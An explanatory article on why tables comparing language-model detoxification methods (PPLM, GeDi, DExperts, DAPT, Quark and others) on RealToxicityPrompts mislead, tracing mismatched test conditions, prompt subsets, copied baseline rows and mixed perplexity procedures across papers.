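# Comparing detoxification methods across papers: why baseline tables can mislead

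## What does a table of detoxification results report?

Detoxifying a language model means changing the model, or the way it generates text, so that it produces less abuse, such as insults, threats and slurs. A paper that proposes a detoxification method usually presents its evidence in one table, with a row for each method and a column for each measure. Readers take the method with the lowest toxicity to be the best, even though the rows often come from different tests, which makes that comparison unsound.

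A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. To test one, researchers give it the opening of a sentence, called the prompt, and the model adds tokens one by one to produce a continuation. Researchers apply a detoxification method to a language model, called the base model. In tables from 2020 to 2022, the base model is mostly a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in sizes from about 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

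### The methods

Two of the methods that recur in these tables retrain the base model. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues the model's training on text with low toxicity. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used about 150,000 web documents from the least toxic 2% of a large corpus. Quark, introduced in the paper of the same name (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes continuations, and a classifier scores them for toxicity. The training program sorts the continuations into five groups by score, labels each one with a special token for its group, and trains the model on the result, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. At test time the model receives the token of the least toxic group.

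The remaining methods change how the base model generates text without changing its parameters. A word filter sets the probability of every word on a blocklist to zero. PPLM (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019, *Plug and Play Language Models*) attaches a small classifier to the model's internal activations and, at every step, shifts those activations along the classifier's gradient, away from toxicity. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) runs a smaller language model alongside the base model. For each candidate token, the smaller model computes how likely the text would be as toxic writing and as non-toxic writing. GeDi uses Bayes' rule to convert these two likelihoods into a probability that the text is non-toxic. It then raises that probability to a power that sets the strength of the method, and multiplies the base model's probability for the token by the result.

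*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) also works by contrast, using one language model fine-tuned on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another fine-tuned on toxic comments (the anti-expert). It samples the next token using the scores z + α(z⁺ − z⁻), where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the raw scores from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α = 2 in the main experiments. Self-debiasing, from *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021), needs no second model and no training. It runs the same model on the prompt alone and on the prompt preceded by a sentence announcing that toxic text follows. If the announcement makes a word more probable, the algorithm multiplies the word's ordinary probability by e^(λΔ), where Δ is the ordinary probability minus the probability after the announcement (so Δ is negative), and λ sets the strength of the reduction.

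None of these methods is the state of the art in 2026. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) groups PPLM, GeDi and DExperts as methods that steer the model during generation, and treats them as a supplement to data filtering, preference tuning and separate classifiers that screen prompts and responses. Evaluation has changed less. The survey credits the 2020 dataset behind most of these tables with introducing the usual metrics, and newer prompt sets extend the same kind of test to 17 or 28 languages. Comparisons across systems are still unreliable, and the survey lists fragmented evaluation protocols among the reasons.

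### The prompts

That dataset is RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Gehman and colleagues took sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored each sentence for toxicity from 0 to 1. They drew 25,000 sentences from each of four equal-width score bands and split every sentence in half by word count, so that each prompt came with its human-written continuation. They then scored the halves separately. After they removed non-English text and overlong prompts, 21,744 "toxic" prompts (those scoring 0.5 or more) and 77,272 "non-toxic" prompts remained. A prompt has about 12 tokens on average.

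The equal bands make RTP far more toxic than the web it came from. Half of the sampled sentences score 0.5 or higher, while only 2.1% of the documents in the corpus do. The label "non-toxic" applies only to the dozen words the model receives, so the full sentence may still be toxic. At least 27,000 non-toxic prompts, more than a third, must come from sentences that scored as toxic when whole, because the two upper bands supplied 50,000 sentences, at most 21,744 of those can have a toxic first half, and filtering removed fewer than 1,000.

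Few papers run all 100,000 prompts through every method. A paper's prompt subset is the part of the dataset it tests on. Liu and colleagues used a random 10,000 of the non-toxic prompts, and Schick and colleagues used the challenging subset, 1,225 prompts on which all five language models in the original study produced highly toxic text.

### The toxicity classifier

No research group can read millions of continuations, so a program scores them, in most of these tables the Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. A researcher sends a short text and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service also scores threats, insults, profanity and several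 other attributes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which use it to evaluate language models.

Researchers disagree about what a score of 0.7 means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a 70% probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the classifier's output. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, so the scores do not match the severity of a text, the share of annotators who would object to it, or the frequency of toxicity in any real body of text. The objection seems right, and the effect can be large. If 2% of a body of text is toxic instead of half, and nothing else changes, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 2%. The scores can still rank texts, but an average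 score of 0.2 is not "half as toxic" as 0.4 in any sense that a reader could check.

Human ratings moderately support the ordering. Gehman and colleagues rated 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves and agreed with the classifier on 80% of them, with a correlation of 0.65. On 100 human-written web documents, they agreed on 88%, with a correlation of 0.83. Schick and colleagues collected human annotations for continuations of 100 challenging prompts. Perspective marked 69% of the ordinary model's continuations as toxic, while the annotators marked 39%. After self-debiasing, these rates fell to 31% and about 20%. The classifier therefore marked far more continuations as toxic than the annotators did, but both showed toxicity falling by roughly half.

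Quark is a harder case because Lu and colleagues used Perspective's score both as the training reward and to grade the results. By the worst-case measure defined below, Quark scores 0.196 in their table and DAPT scores 0.428. When human raters compared pairs of outputs from the two, they picked each as the less toxic 12% of the time. Some disagreement is expected because the table's measure uses only the worst of 25 continuations, but a tie among raters is still a poor match for a Quark score less than half of DAPT's.

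Jigsaw has also retrained the classifier over the years, so *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) urges caution when comparing results directly between studies. The service will end on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### The metrics

Suppose a test has N prompts and the model writes k continuations for each, usually 25. Let sᵢⱼ be the classifier's score for continuation j of prompt i. Gehman and colleagues defined the two metrics that most tables report. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts:

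EMT = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more:

TP = (1/N) Σᵢ [maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5]

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false.

In an invented example, a model continues the prompt "When the train was late again, the man on the platform" five times, and the continuations score 0.08, 0.31, 0.12, 0.57 and 0.22. The maximum is 0.57, so for this single prompt EMT is 0.57 and TP is 1. A method that lowered the other four scores to 0 would change neither figure. If the worst continuation had scored 0.49, EMT would be only 0.08 lower, but TP would drop from 1 to 0. If the test had stopped after three continuations, EMT would be 0.31 and TP would be 0, with the same model and prompt.

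Two simpler measures count every continuation. The toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that score 0.5 or more, here 1 in 5, or 0.2. Mean toxicity is the average of all scores, here 0.26. With one continuation per prompt, TP equals the toxic fraction and EMT equals mean toxicity. Schick and colleagues used one continuation per prompt, so the "empirical probability" in their table is a toxic fraction, although Gehman and colleagues use the same phrase for a figure based on the worst of 25 continuations. In GeDi's original test, Krause and colleagues asked people to rate 100 samples per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and the average fell from 1.45 for plain GPT-2 XL to 1.17 and 1.13 for two versions of GeDi. They reported none of the four measures above, so any EMT or TP for GeDi comes from a later test.

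Most tables add a column for fluency, because a model can score low on toxicity by producing incoherent text. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model gives to each token of a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Liu and colleagues used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to compute the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how predictable the output is to another model. Gehman and colleagues, and Schick and colleagues, computed the detoxified model's own perplexity on existing human text, which measures how well it still predicts ordinary writing. These two quantities are not comparable, although tables label both "perplexity".

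Part of the main table from Liu and colleagues shows the usual form:

| Method | EMT | TP | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 Large) | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts (large) | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |

Even within one table, the comparison between methods depends on the column. DExperts scores about 13% lower than GeDi on EMT and 41% lower on TP. GeDi beats DAPT on both toxicity measures, but its perplexity is nearly twice as high.

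### Six inputs to one score

For a given metric, the number in a cell depends on at least six things:

score = f(method, base model, prompts, k, decoding settings, classifier)

Decoding settings are the rules for picking each token from the model's probabilities, plus the maximum length of the continuation. For example, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Top-k sampling draws from the k most likely tokens (this k is not the number of continuations), and greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Apart from random variation, the difference between two rows measures the difference between two methods only if the other five inputs are the same. Otherwise it also includes the effects of whatever else changed, and readers can't tell from the number how much of it comes from the method.

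Liu and colleagues came close to this standard. Every row in the extract above uses GPT-2 Large, 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens, nucleus sampling at 0.9 and Perspective. The exception is PPLM, which they ran on only 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts because it is so slow. They picked the 1,000 at random, so PPLM's score is noisier but not biased.

The table in which Gehman and colleagues first compared detoxification methods on RTP uses different settings for different rows. PPLM has the lowest toxicity in all six columns, but its row comes from GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, 10,000 prompts, 10 continuations per prompt and top-k sampling from 10 tokens. The other rows come from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with the full 100,000 prompts, 25 continuations per prompt and nucleus sampling. The change of base model probably matters little, since the same researchers found similar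 toxicity in the two sizes. But the difference in continuations alone favours PPLM, because the expected maximum of 10 draws can never exceed that of 25 draws from the same model. The caption mentions the smaller prompt set but describes the scores as taken over 25 generations. PPLM's 10 continuations and the other differences are given only in the text and appendix. The table therefore can't show how much of PPLM's lead over DAPT comes from the method itself.

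## Does the same method get the same score in different papers?

A method does not reliably get the same score in different papers, even when the papers share a dataset, a classifier, both metrics and some authors. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues tested plain GPT-2, DAPT and PPLM on RTP, and in 2021 Liu and colleagues tested all three again. Three researchers worked on both papers. The table shows the scores on non-toxic prompts, along with the base model and prompts used for each.

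| Method | Year | Base model | Non-toxic prompts | EMT | TP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | GPT-2 Small (124M) | about 77,000 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| None | 2021 | GPT-2 Large (774M) | 10,000 | 0.527 | 0.520 |
| DAPT | 2020 | GPT-2 Small | about 77,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| DAPT | 2021 | GPT-2 Large | 10,000 | 0.428 | 0.360 |
| PPLM | 2020 | GPT-2 Medium (355M) | the non-toxic part of a set of 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
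| PPLM | 2021 | GPT-2 Large | 1,000 | 0.520 | 0.518 |

Plain GPT-2 scores nearly the same in both tests, but the tests are not interchangeable. DAPT lowers TP by 52% in the 2020 test and by 31% in the 2021 test. PPLM lowers it by 65% in the 2020 test, the largest reduction of any method in that paper, but by less than 1% in the 2021 test.

Liu and colleagues trained DAPT by the earlier recipe, with the same choice of training documents and three passes over them. They also kept the 25 continuations and the nucleus sampling, and drew their smaller set of prompts at random. The difference in scores therefore most likely comes from their base model, which has six times as many parameters, although Jigsaw may also have changed the classifier between the two tests.

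PPLM changed in more ways. Its classifier has to fit the base model's activations, which are wider in GPT-2 Large than in GPT-2 Medium. Gehman and colleagues could use the classifier that PPLM's developers had released, but Liu and colleagues had to train a new one on the same data. They then tried five step sizes (how far each update pushes the activations) and four update counts on a sample of twenty prompts. They chose a step size of 0.20, ten times the one in the 2020 test. A larger step should detoxify more if the classifier pushes the activations in the right direction, so the near-zero effect is surprising. The new classifier may have worked badly in the larger model, or twenty prompts may have been too few to find good settings. The 2020 score may also overstate how well PPLM works, since it comes from fewer continuations per prompt and a narrower choice of tokens.

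Human ratings suggest the 2021 version of PPLM did leave most of the toxicity in place. When Lu and colleagues asked people to compare Quark with plain GPT-2, the raters found Quark's text less toxic in 21% of pairs and GPT-2's in 7%. Against PPLM, the figures were 20% and 8%. If PPLM had removed much of the toxicity, Quark's lead over it should have been clearly smaller than its lead over GPT-2. This assumes the raters saw text from the same version of PPLM that Liu and colleagues scored, which is likely but not stated.

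### Merging tables can produce a false ranking

Suppose a reader wants to know whether PPLM or GeDi detoxifies better. Gehman and colleagues did not test GeDi, so the reader takes PPLM's scores from their paper and GeDi's from Liu and colleagues. PPLM appears better on both EMT (0.32 vs. 0.363) and TP (0.17 vs. 0.217). Its EMT also comes within 0.006 of that of the large version of DExperts, the method Liu and colleagues proposed.

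When Liu and colleagues ran both methods on GPT-2 Large, PPLM did far worse than GeDi, with an EMT of 0.520 and a TP of 0.518. The merged table therefore ranks the two methods in the wrong order on both metrics. A reader couldn't tell this from the table, because all the numbers have the same metric names, refer to non-toxic RTP prompts and come from the same classifier.

The same mistake is possible with a single paper's results. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RELC, a reinforcement-learning method in which a second language model marks the toxic passages in each output, so that the model in training gets feedback on particular words as well as on the whole text. In the main detoxification table, which limits continuations to 20 tokens, RELC's average maximum toxicity is 0.133. A separate comparison with a rival method, Fine-Grained RLHF, uses the rival's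 test settings, including a limit of 48 tokens. In that comparison, RELC scores 0.050 and Fine-Grained RLHF scores 0.081.

RELC scores better than its rival in the only test that includes both methods. But adding the rival's 0.081 to the main table would make the rival look much better than RELC, which scores 0.133 there. RELC's own score fell by more than half between the two tests. Longer continuations give a model more room to write something toxic, so the token limit alone is unlikely to explain the drop, and other settings probably changed too.

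### DAPT and the word filter change places

In those cases, a matched test shows which ranking to trust. But for DAPT and word filtering, two papers each ran both methods under one set of conditions and got opposite results.

Gehman and colleagues concluded that methods needing more data or computing power, such as DAPT, detoxify better than simple ones, such as a filter that bans "bad" words. DAPT beats the word filter in all six columns of their table, which cover toxic prompts, non-toxic prompts and generation without a prompt. On non-toxic prompts, DAPT has an EMT of 0.37 and a TP of 0.23, compared with 0.48 and 0.43 for the filter. On toxic prompts, DAPT's TP is 0.59 and the filter's is 0.81.

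Schick and colleagues found the reverse. On the challenging subset, plain GPT-2 XL wrote a toxic continuation for 61.1% of prompts. DAPT lowered the figure to 51.5% and the word filter to 44.5%, and they described DAPT as the less effective of the two. At least five conditions differ between the papers:

| Condition | Gehman et al. (2020) | Schick et al. (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-2 Small, 124M parameters | GPT-2 XL, 1.5B parameters |
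| Prompts | all of RTP | the 1,225 challenging prompts |
| Decoding | nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | beam search, 3 beams |
| Continuations per prompt | 25, of which the worst counts | 1 |
| DAPT training text | about 150,000 documents, none scoring above 0.032 | 10,000 documents, each below 0.25 on every attribute |

The training text is an obvious possible cause. Schick and colleagues trained DAPT on one-fifteenth as many documents and allowed much more toxic ones, which would weaken DAPT without affecting the word filter.

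The prompts could also matter. Gehman and colleagues noticed that the challenging prompts tend to be toxic themselves, contain an opening quotation mark, or break off inside a stock phrase, as in "full of". When the phrase usually ends in a swear word, a filter that blocks the word prevents that ending. Toxic prompts alone did not reverse the order of the methods in the 2020 test, but the challenging subset is a narrower selection.

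Beam search may also favour the filter. It keeps the three most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end, with no random choice. Suppose training with DAPT cuts the probability of a swear word from 60% to 45%, and no other word reaches 45%. The model would write the word a quarter less often under random sampling, but it may well write it every time under beam search because the word is still the most probable. A word filter sets the probability to zero, so it changes the output in both cases.

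The reversal could come from any of these differences, the larger base model, the single continuation, or some combination of them. If each of the five conditions has two settings, there are 32 possible tests, and the two papers cover two of them. Neither paper includes an intermediate test, such as the larger DAPT corpus on the challenging subset, that would separate one cause from the rest. It is safest to read each ranking as holding under its own conditions, since neither paper supports a general claim about how DAPT compares with word filters.

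Even within the later test, the ranking depends on the kind of toxicity. Schick and colleagues also measured five other attributes. The filter does better on three of them, the two methods tie on attacks against a person's identity at 14.3%, and DAPT does better on threats, at 12.7% against 15.4%. A threat can be made without any banned word, as in one GPT-2 XL continuation from this study that repeats "I'm going to kill you".

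### Copied rows lose their labels

A researcher who copies baseline scores instead of measuring them again also has to copy the conditions they were measured under. The PPLM row from 2021 shows how those conditions can be left out.

Liu and colleagues labelled the row "PPLM (10%)" and explained in the caption that they had tested PPLM on 1,000 prompts and everything else on 10,000. In 2022 Lu and colleagues copied the row into the main table of the Quark paper, with the same EMT of 0.520 and TP of 0.518. They credited the source but dropped the "(10%)", and they mentioned only the 10,000 test prompts when describing the experiment. In 2024 Cao and colleagues copied the row from the Quark paper and captioned their whole table as results on 10,000 prompts, although the PPLM scores came from 1,000.

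The smaller sample does modest damage to the toxicity comparison because it only adds noise. But that noise is about as large as the EMT gap between PPLM and plain GPT-2 (0.007), so readers needed the original label to judge whether PPLM had any effect.

The DExperts scores also lost a label when they were copied. Liu and colleagues tested the method with small, medium and large experts. The small version had the lowest EMT (0.302) but a perplexity of 38.20, while the large one had an EMT of 0.314 and a perplexity of 32.41. Lu and colleagues copied the large version's scores and labelled them simply "DExperts", so their readers don't see that other expert sizes gave a different trade-off between toxicity and perplexity.

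In most other respects, the Quark paper is a good example of inheritance. Lu and colleagues used the same base model, 10,000 prompts, sampling rule and number of continuations as their source. Two of them had also worked on the DExperts paper. The remaining mismatch in the toxicity columns is the date of the classifier, because Lu and colleagues scored Quark between January and May 2022 and the copied scores date from 2021 or earlier.

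### A perplexity column with two sources

The fluency column of the Quark table has a more serious problem. These are the perplexities in the three papers:

| Method | Liu et al. (2021) | Lu et al. (2022) | Cao et al. (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 Large) | 25.45 | 11.31 | 11.31 |
| PPLM | 32.58 | 32.58 | 32.58 |
| DAPT | 31.21 | 31.21 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 60.03 | 60.03 | 60.03 |
| DExperts (large) | 32.41 | 32.41 | 32.14 |
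| PPO | – | 14.27 | 14.27 |
| Quark | – | 12.47 | 12.47 |
| RELC | – | – | 11.72 |

Lu and colleagues ran the PPO (proximal policy optimisation) baseline, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, themselves. They attributed all the other baselines to Liu and colleagues in both the caption and the appendix. Four of the five perplexities match that source, but for plain GPT-2 Lu and colleagues report 11.31 and Liu and colleagues report 25.45. Both papers describe the same measure, the perplexity of the continuations according to GPT-2 XL, and the appendix does not explain the difference.

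A typing error is unlikely, because the same substitution appears in a second experiment. Lu and colleagues also tested whether Quark could steer the sentiment of a text, and again copied their baselines. Their table gives plain GPT-2 a perplexity of 11.42, where Liu and colleagues reported 29.28 for one direction of steering, but nearly all the other perplexities match. Most likely, Lu and colleagues measured plain GPT-2 again, with a changed procedure that gives lower values, and left the other rows as they were. The column therefore mixes results from different procedures, at least in its GPT-2 row. Quark's 12.47 and PPO's 14.27 were probably measured the new way too, since the same team produced them and both methods penalise a model for drifting away from GPT-2, but the paper does not confirm this.

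The mixture changes what the table appears to show. In the source, DExperts raises perplexity by 27% over plain GPT-2, and DAPT raises it by 23%. In the table, where GPT-2 scores 11.31, the same two methods appear to almost triple perplexity. Lu and colleagues concluded from the table that earlier methods generally sacrifice language quality while Quark stays close to GPT-2. The claim about earlier methods is much weaker than the column suggests, at least for DExperts and DAPT. The claim about Quark may well be right, if its score of 12.47 and GPT-2's 11.31 come from the same procedure.

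Their own human ratings also give no sign of the threefold loss in fluency that the column implies for DExperts. Raters found Quark more fluent than plain GPT-2 in 26% of pairs and less fluent in 19%. Against DExperts, the figures were 26% and 21%. If DExperts had damaged fluency that badly, Quark's lead over it should have been larger than its lead over GPT-2, but it was slightly smaller. The differences are small, though, and the test used only 100 prompts.

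The other half of the Quark table gives results on WritingPrompts, a dataset for story writing. Liu and colleagues did not test on it, so Lu and colleagues must have obtained these baseline scores themselves, despite the caption. The same gap in perplexity appears, with plain GPT-2 at 12.99 and Quark at 14.49, but DAPT at 38.11 and DExperts at 42.53. DAPT's perplexity might really be three times GPT-2's on story prompts, but it seems more likely that the team used two procedures here as well.

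Copying also spreads mistakes. Cao and colleagues give 32.14 for DExperts where both earlier papers give 32.41, a harmless swap of two digits. An error in the sentiment experiment matters more. Liu and colleagues reported a perplexity of 45.83 for DExperts when it steered text towards positive sentiment, but Lu and colleagues printed 25.83, and Cao and colleagues then reprinted that figure. The wrong figure makes DExperts look more fluent than DAPT, at 30.52, although DAPT was well ahead in the original results.

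### The case for copying scores

One good reason for researchers to copy baseline scores from earlier papers is that rerunning the methods can take a lot of computing time and many scoring requests. Liu and colleagues measured 25.39 seconds for PPLM to write one 20-token continuation on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts would take about 73 days, and even their reduced test took about a week of computing. Scoring the output takes another 250,000 requests to Perspective per method, and Lu and colleagues thanked the service's team for raising their quota.

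But PPLM is unusually slow. By the same measurements, GeDi would need about 19 hours for the full test, the large version of DExperts about 23 hours, and plain GPT-2 less than seven. DAPT needs training first, but then generates as fast as plain GPT-2. Running time is a good reason to test PPLM on fewer prompts, or to copy its row with the label attached, but a weaker reason to copy the rest of the table, especially for a team with the equipment to train a new model.

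The other reason to copy a published score is fairness to earlier work. The people who developed a method usually know how to get the best from it, and a competitor who reruns it has little incentive to tune it as carefully as their own. The collapse in PPLM's scores between 2020 and 2021 shows that this concern is realistic, whatever the cause of the collapse.

However, the argument only works if the copied score comes from the method's own developers. In the Quark paper, the DExperts row meets this condition, but the PPLM row comes from a competing team's rerun on a base model that PPLM's developers had not used. Copying the PPLM row therefore keeps the competing team's tuning.

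Researchers can also respect a method's original tuning without copying its published scores. For GeDi, Liu and colleagues downloaded the developers' trained model, applied the recommended settings and tested it on their own prompts. Those settings include a penalty on repeated words that Liu and colleagues do not list for DExperts or DAPT, so the rows no longer share every decoding rule. But readers can find that difference in the appendix and allow for it, which they could not do if the row had been copied without its conditions.

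## How much does the choice of prompts change the score?

In the original test by Gehman and colleagues, untreated GPT-2 has an EMT of 0.75 on RTP's toxic prompts and 0.51 on the non-toxic ones. This gap of 0.24 is larger than the effect of any detoxification method in their table, where the biggest is PPLM's reduction of 0.23 on toxic prompts. It is also larger than the differences between the language models they tested. Scores for GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL, a model that takes a code for the kind of text to imitate (here web pages or Wikipedia), range from 0.71 to 0.78 on toxic prompts and from 0.49 to 0.58 on non-toxic ones.

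### The prompt sets in use

A paper that reports results "on RealToxicityPrompts" may have used one of several subsets of the dataset. Gehman and colleagues ran most methods on the whole dataset and reported toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. That split depends on the classifier, since a new version can move a prompt across the 0.5 threshold. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 random non-toxic prompts to study users who receive harmful text unexpectedly. Lu and colleagues, and later Cao and colleagues, also used non-toxic prompts when they copied the scores.

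*Whispering Experts* (2024), which describes a way to reduce toxicity by intervening on a model's neurons, reports results for 5,000 prompts drawn at random from the whole dataset, both toxic and non-toxic. To justify the small sample, the paper cites Liu and colleagues' use of 1,000 prompts. In their main comparison of methods, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 prompts only for PPLM, and all the prompts were non-toxic.

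Other researchers prefer the challenging subset. Schick and colleagues used it in 2021, and Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, used it to test a combination of DAPT and self-debiasing. In 2026, Singh, Xu and colleagues, in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, and Duan, Yin and colleagues, in *Projecting Out the Malice*, tested new methods on it. Duan and colleagues added about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a collection of 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages. They describe the prompts they selected as "highly likely to trigger" toxic responses, but they don't explain in their account of the dataset how they judged that likelihood.

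| Prompt set | Size | How the researchers chose it | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of RTP, reported by class | 21,744 toxic, 77,272 non-toxic | everything left after filtering | Gehman and colleagues |
| Random non-toxic prompts | 10,000 (1,000 for PPLM) | random draw from the non-toxic class | Liu and colleagues; Lu and colleagues; Cao and colleagues |
| Random prompts of both classes | 5,000 | random draw from all of RTP | *Whispering Experts* |
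| Challenging subset | 1,225 or 1,199 | all five original models had produced highly toxic text | Schick and colleagues; Park and Rudzicz; Duan and colleagues; Singh and colleagues |
| Part of PolygloToxicityPrompts | about 1,500 | English prompts thought likely to trigger toxicity | Duan and colleagues |

General evaluation tools handle RTP differently. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark, uses it without further pre-processing. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) describes a software library that splits it into challenging prompts and the rest. The rest is a misleading control group, because it would contain more than 20,000 toxic prompts, about 21% of its total, even if every challenging prompt were toxic.

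Researchers also disagree about what kind of prompts these are. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* describes RTP as prompts "designed to cause toxic language generation", although people wrote the sentences for ordinary web pages and 78% of the prompts are non-toxic. A student-style replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), calls the dataset "representative of real-world text distribution", although Gehman and colleagues deliberately oversampled toxic sentences. Gehman and colleagues picked out the challenging prompts after seeing what five particular models had written, but Duan and colleagues and Singh and colleagues describe those prompts as designed to elicit toxicity. The way the prompts were chosen affects how far the scores carry over to other models.

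Even the size of the challenging subset is uncertain. The 2020 paper, Schick and colleagues, and Park and Rudzicz all give 1,225 prompts. Duan and colleagues give 1,199, a choice they credit to two earlier papers, and don't explain the missing 26. Park and Rudzicz's percentages suggest that they may have used 1,199 too. One of their methods produced toxic text for 9.17% of prompts, which matches 110 out of 1,199 but no whole number out of 1,225 (112 would be 9.14% and 113 would be 9.22%). Of the 38 percentages with two decimal places in their RTP table, 36 correspond to a whole number of prompts out of 1,199.

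Park and Rudzicz therefore almost certainly ran 1,199 prompts, with one continuation each, and took the number 1,225 from the 2020 paper. The most likely explanation is that the public file differs from the version used in that paper. The catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 99,442 prompts in the released dataset, while the two classes in the 2020 paper add up to 99,016. It is unclear why the release has more prompts overall but fewer challenging ones.

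Removing the 26 prompts has little effect on the score. If a model averages 0.45 on the larger set, removing them changes the average by at most about 0.012, and only if all 26 had scored 1. The other choices in the table above can change a score by far more.

### Mixing toxic and non-toxic prompts

EMT is an average over prompts, so the score on a mixed set follows directly from the scores on its parts. If w is the share of toxic prompts, then

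EMT = w × EMT(toxic) + (1 − w) × EMT(non-toxic)

For untreated GPT-2, the score is 0.51 + 0.24w, where w is the share of prompts that are toxic, so each additional ten percentage points of toxic prompts raises the score by 0.024. The table applies this formula to three rows of the 2020 results. The second line uses RTP's own proportions, 21,744 toxic prompts out of 99,016.

| Share of toxic prompts | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with word filter | GPT-2 with DAPT |
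|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 22% (all of RTP) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Every line of this table ranks the methods in the same order, but comparing numbers from different lines can mislead. The word filter lowers the score on every line, yet its score on all of RTP (0.52) looks slightly worse than that of untreated GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts (0.51). DAPT's score on toxic prompts (0.57) also looks worse than that 0.51. If toxic prompts made up 70% of its test, DAPT would score 0.51 overall and appear no better than untreated GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts.

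Gehman and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 on the most toxic 2% of their corpus, to see how toxic further training could make a model. This version has an EMT of 0.69 on non-toxic prompts, while ordinary GPT-2 has 0.75 on toxic prompts. A reader who compared these scores without noticing that the prompts differ could even conclude that training on toxic text makes a model safer.

Even a partial difference in the mix of prompts can change the score. *Whispering Experts* uses a set in which 22% of prompts are toxic, while Liu and colleagues use only non-toxic prompts. In the 2020 figures, raising the toxic share from zero to 22% is enough to increase GPT-2's TP from 0.48 to 0.57. That change is larger than the effect of the word filter, which lowers TP on non-toxic prompts by 0.05.

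Comparing percentage reductions from each paper's own untreated model, rather than raw scores, helps with EMT but works badly for TP. DAPT lowers EMT by 27% on non-toxic prompts and 24% on toxic ones. It lowers TP by 52% on non-toxic prompts, from 0.48 to 0.23, but by only 33% on toxic prompts, from 0.88 to 0.59. PPLM lowers TP by 65% on non-toxic prompts and 44% on toxic ones.

Much of the difference may come from the metric itself. With 25 continuations per prompt, TP is close to its ceiling on toxic prompts and falls slowly as a model improves. If every prompt in a class carried the same risk q per continuation, TP would equal 1 − (1 − q)²⁵. DAPT's scores would then correspond to a fall in q from 8.1% to 3.5% on toxic prompts and from 2.6% to 1.0% on non-toxic prompts, which are similar reductions of 57% and 60%. Real prompts vary widely in risk, so the exact figures are unreliable, but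 a method could work equally well on both kinds of prompt and still produce very different percentage reductions in TP.

If a paper reports scores for the two classes separately, a reader can calculate the score for any mixture. A single score for a mixed set is not enough to do this, because many pairs of class scores would produce the same average.

### Random subsets add noise

Testing on fewer prompts does not bias the score if the researchers draw them at random. The sample's score will typically differ from the full set's by about the standard error, which is the standard deviation across prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts sampled. Gehman and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.22 for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts. For TP, which records only a yes or a no per prompt, the standard deviation can be calculated from the score and is about 0.5 when TP is near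 one half.

| Number of random prompts | Standard error of EMT | Standard error of TP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

TP is more than twice as noisy as the other metric, so it needs about five times as many prompts for the same precision.

In the PPLM row from Liu and colleagues, EMT is only 0.007 below that of plain GPT-2. If scores varied as much in their test as in the 2020 one, this difference has a standard error of 0.007, so two tests of the same unaltered model would often differ by that much. The difference in TP is 0.002, with a standard error of 0.017. The toxicity columns therefore give no evidence that PPLM had any effect in this test, but they don't rule one out, since a true EMT reduction of 0.01 or even 0.02 would also be compatible with the result.

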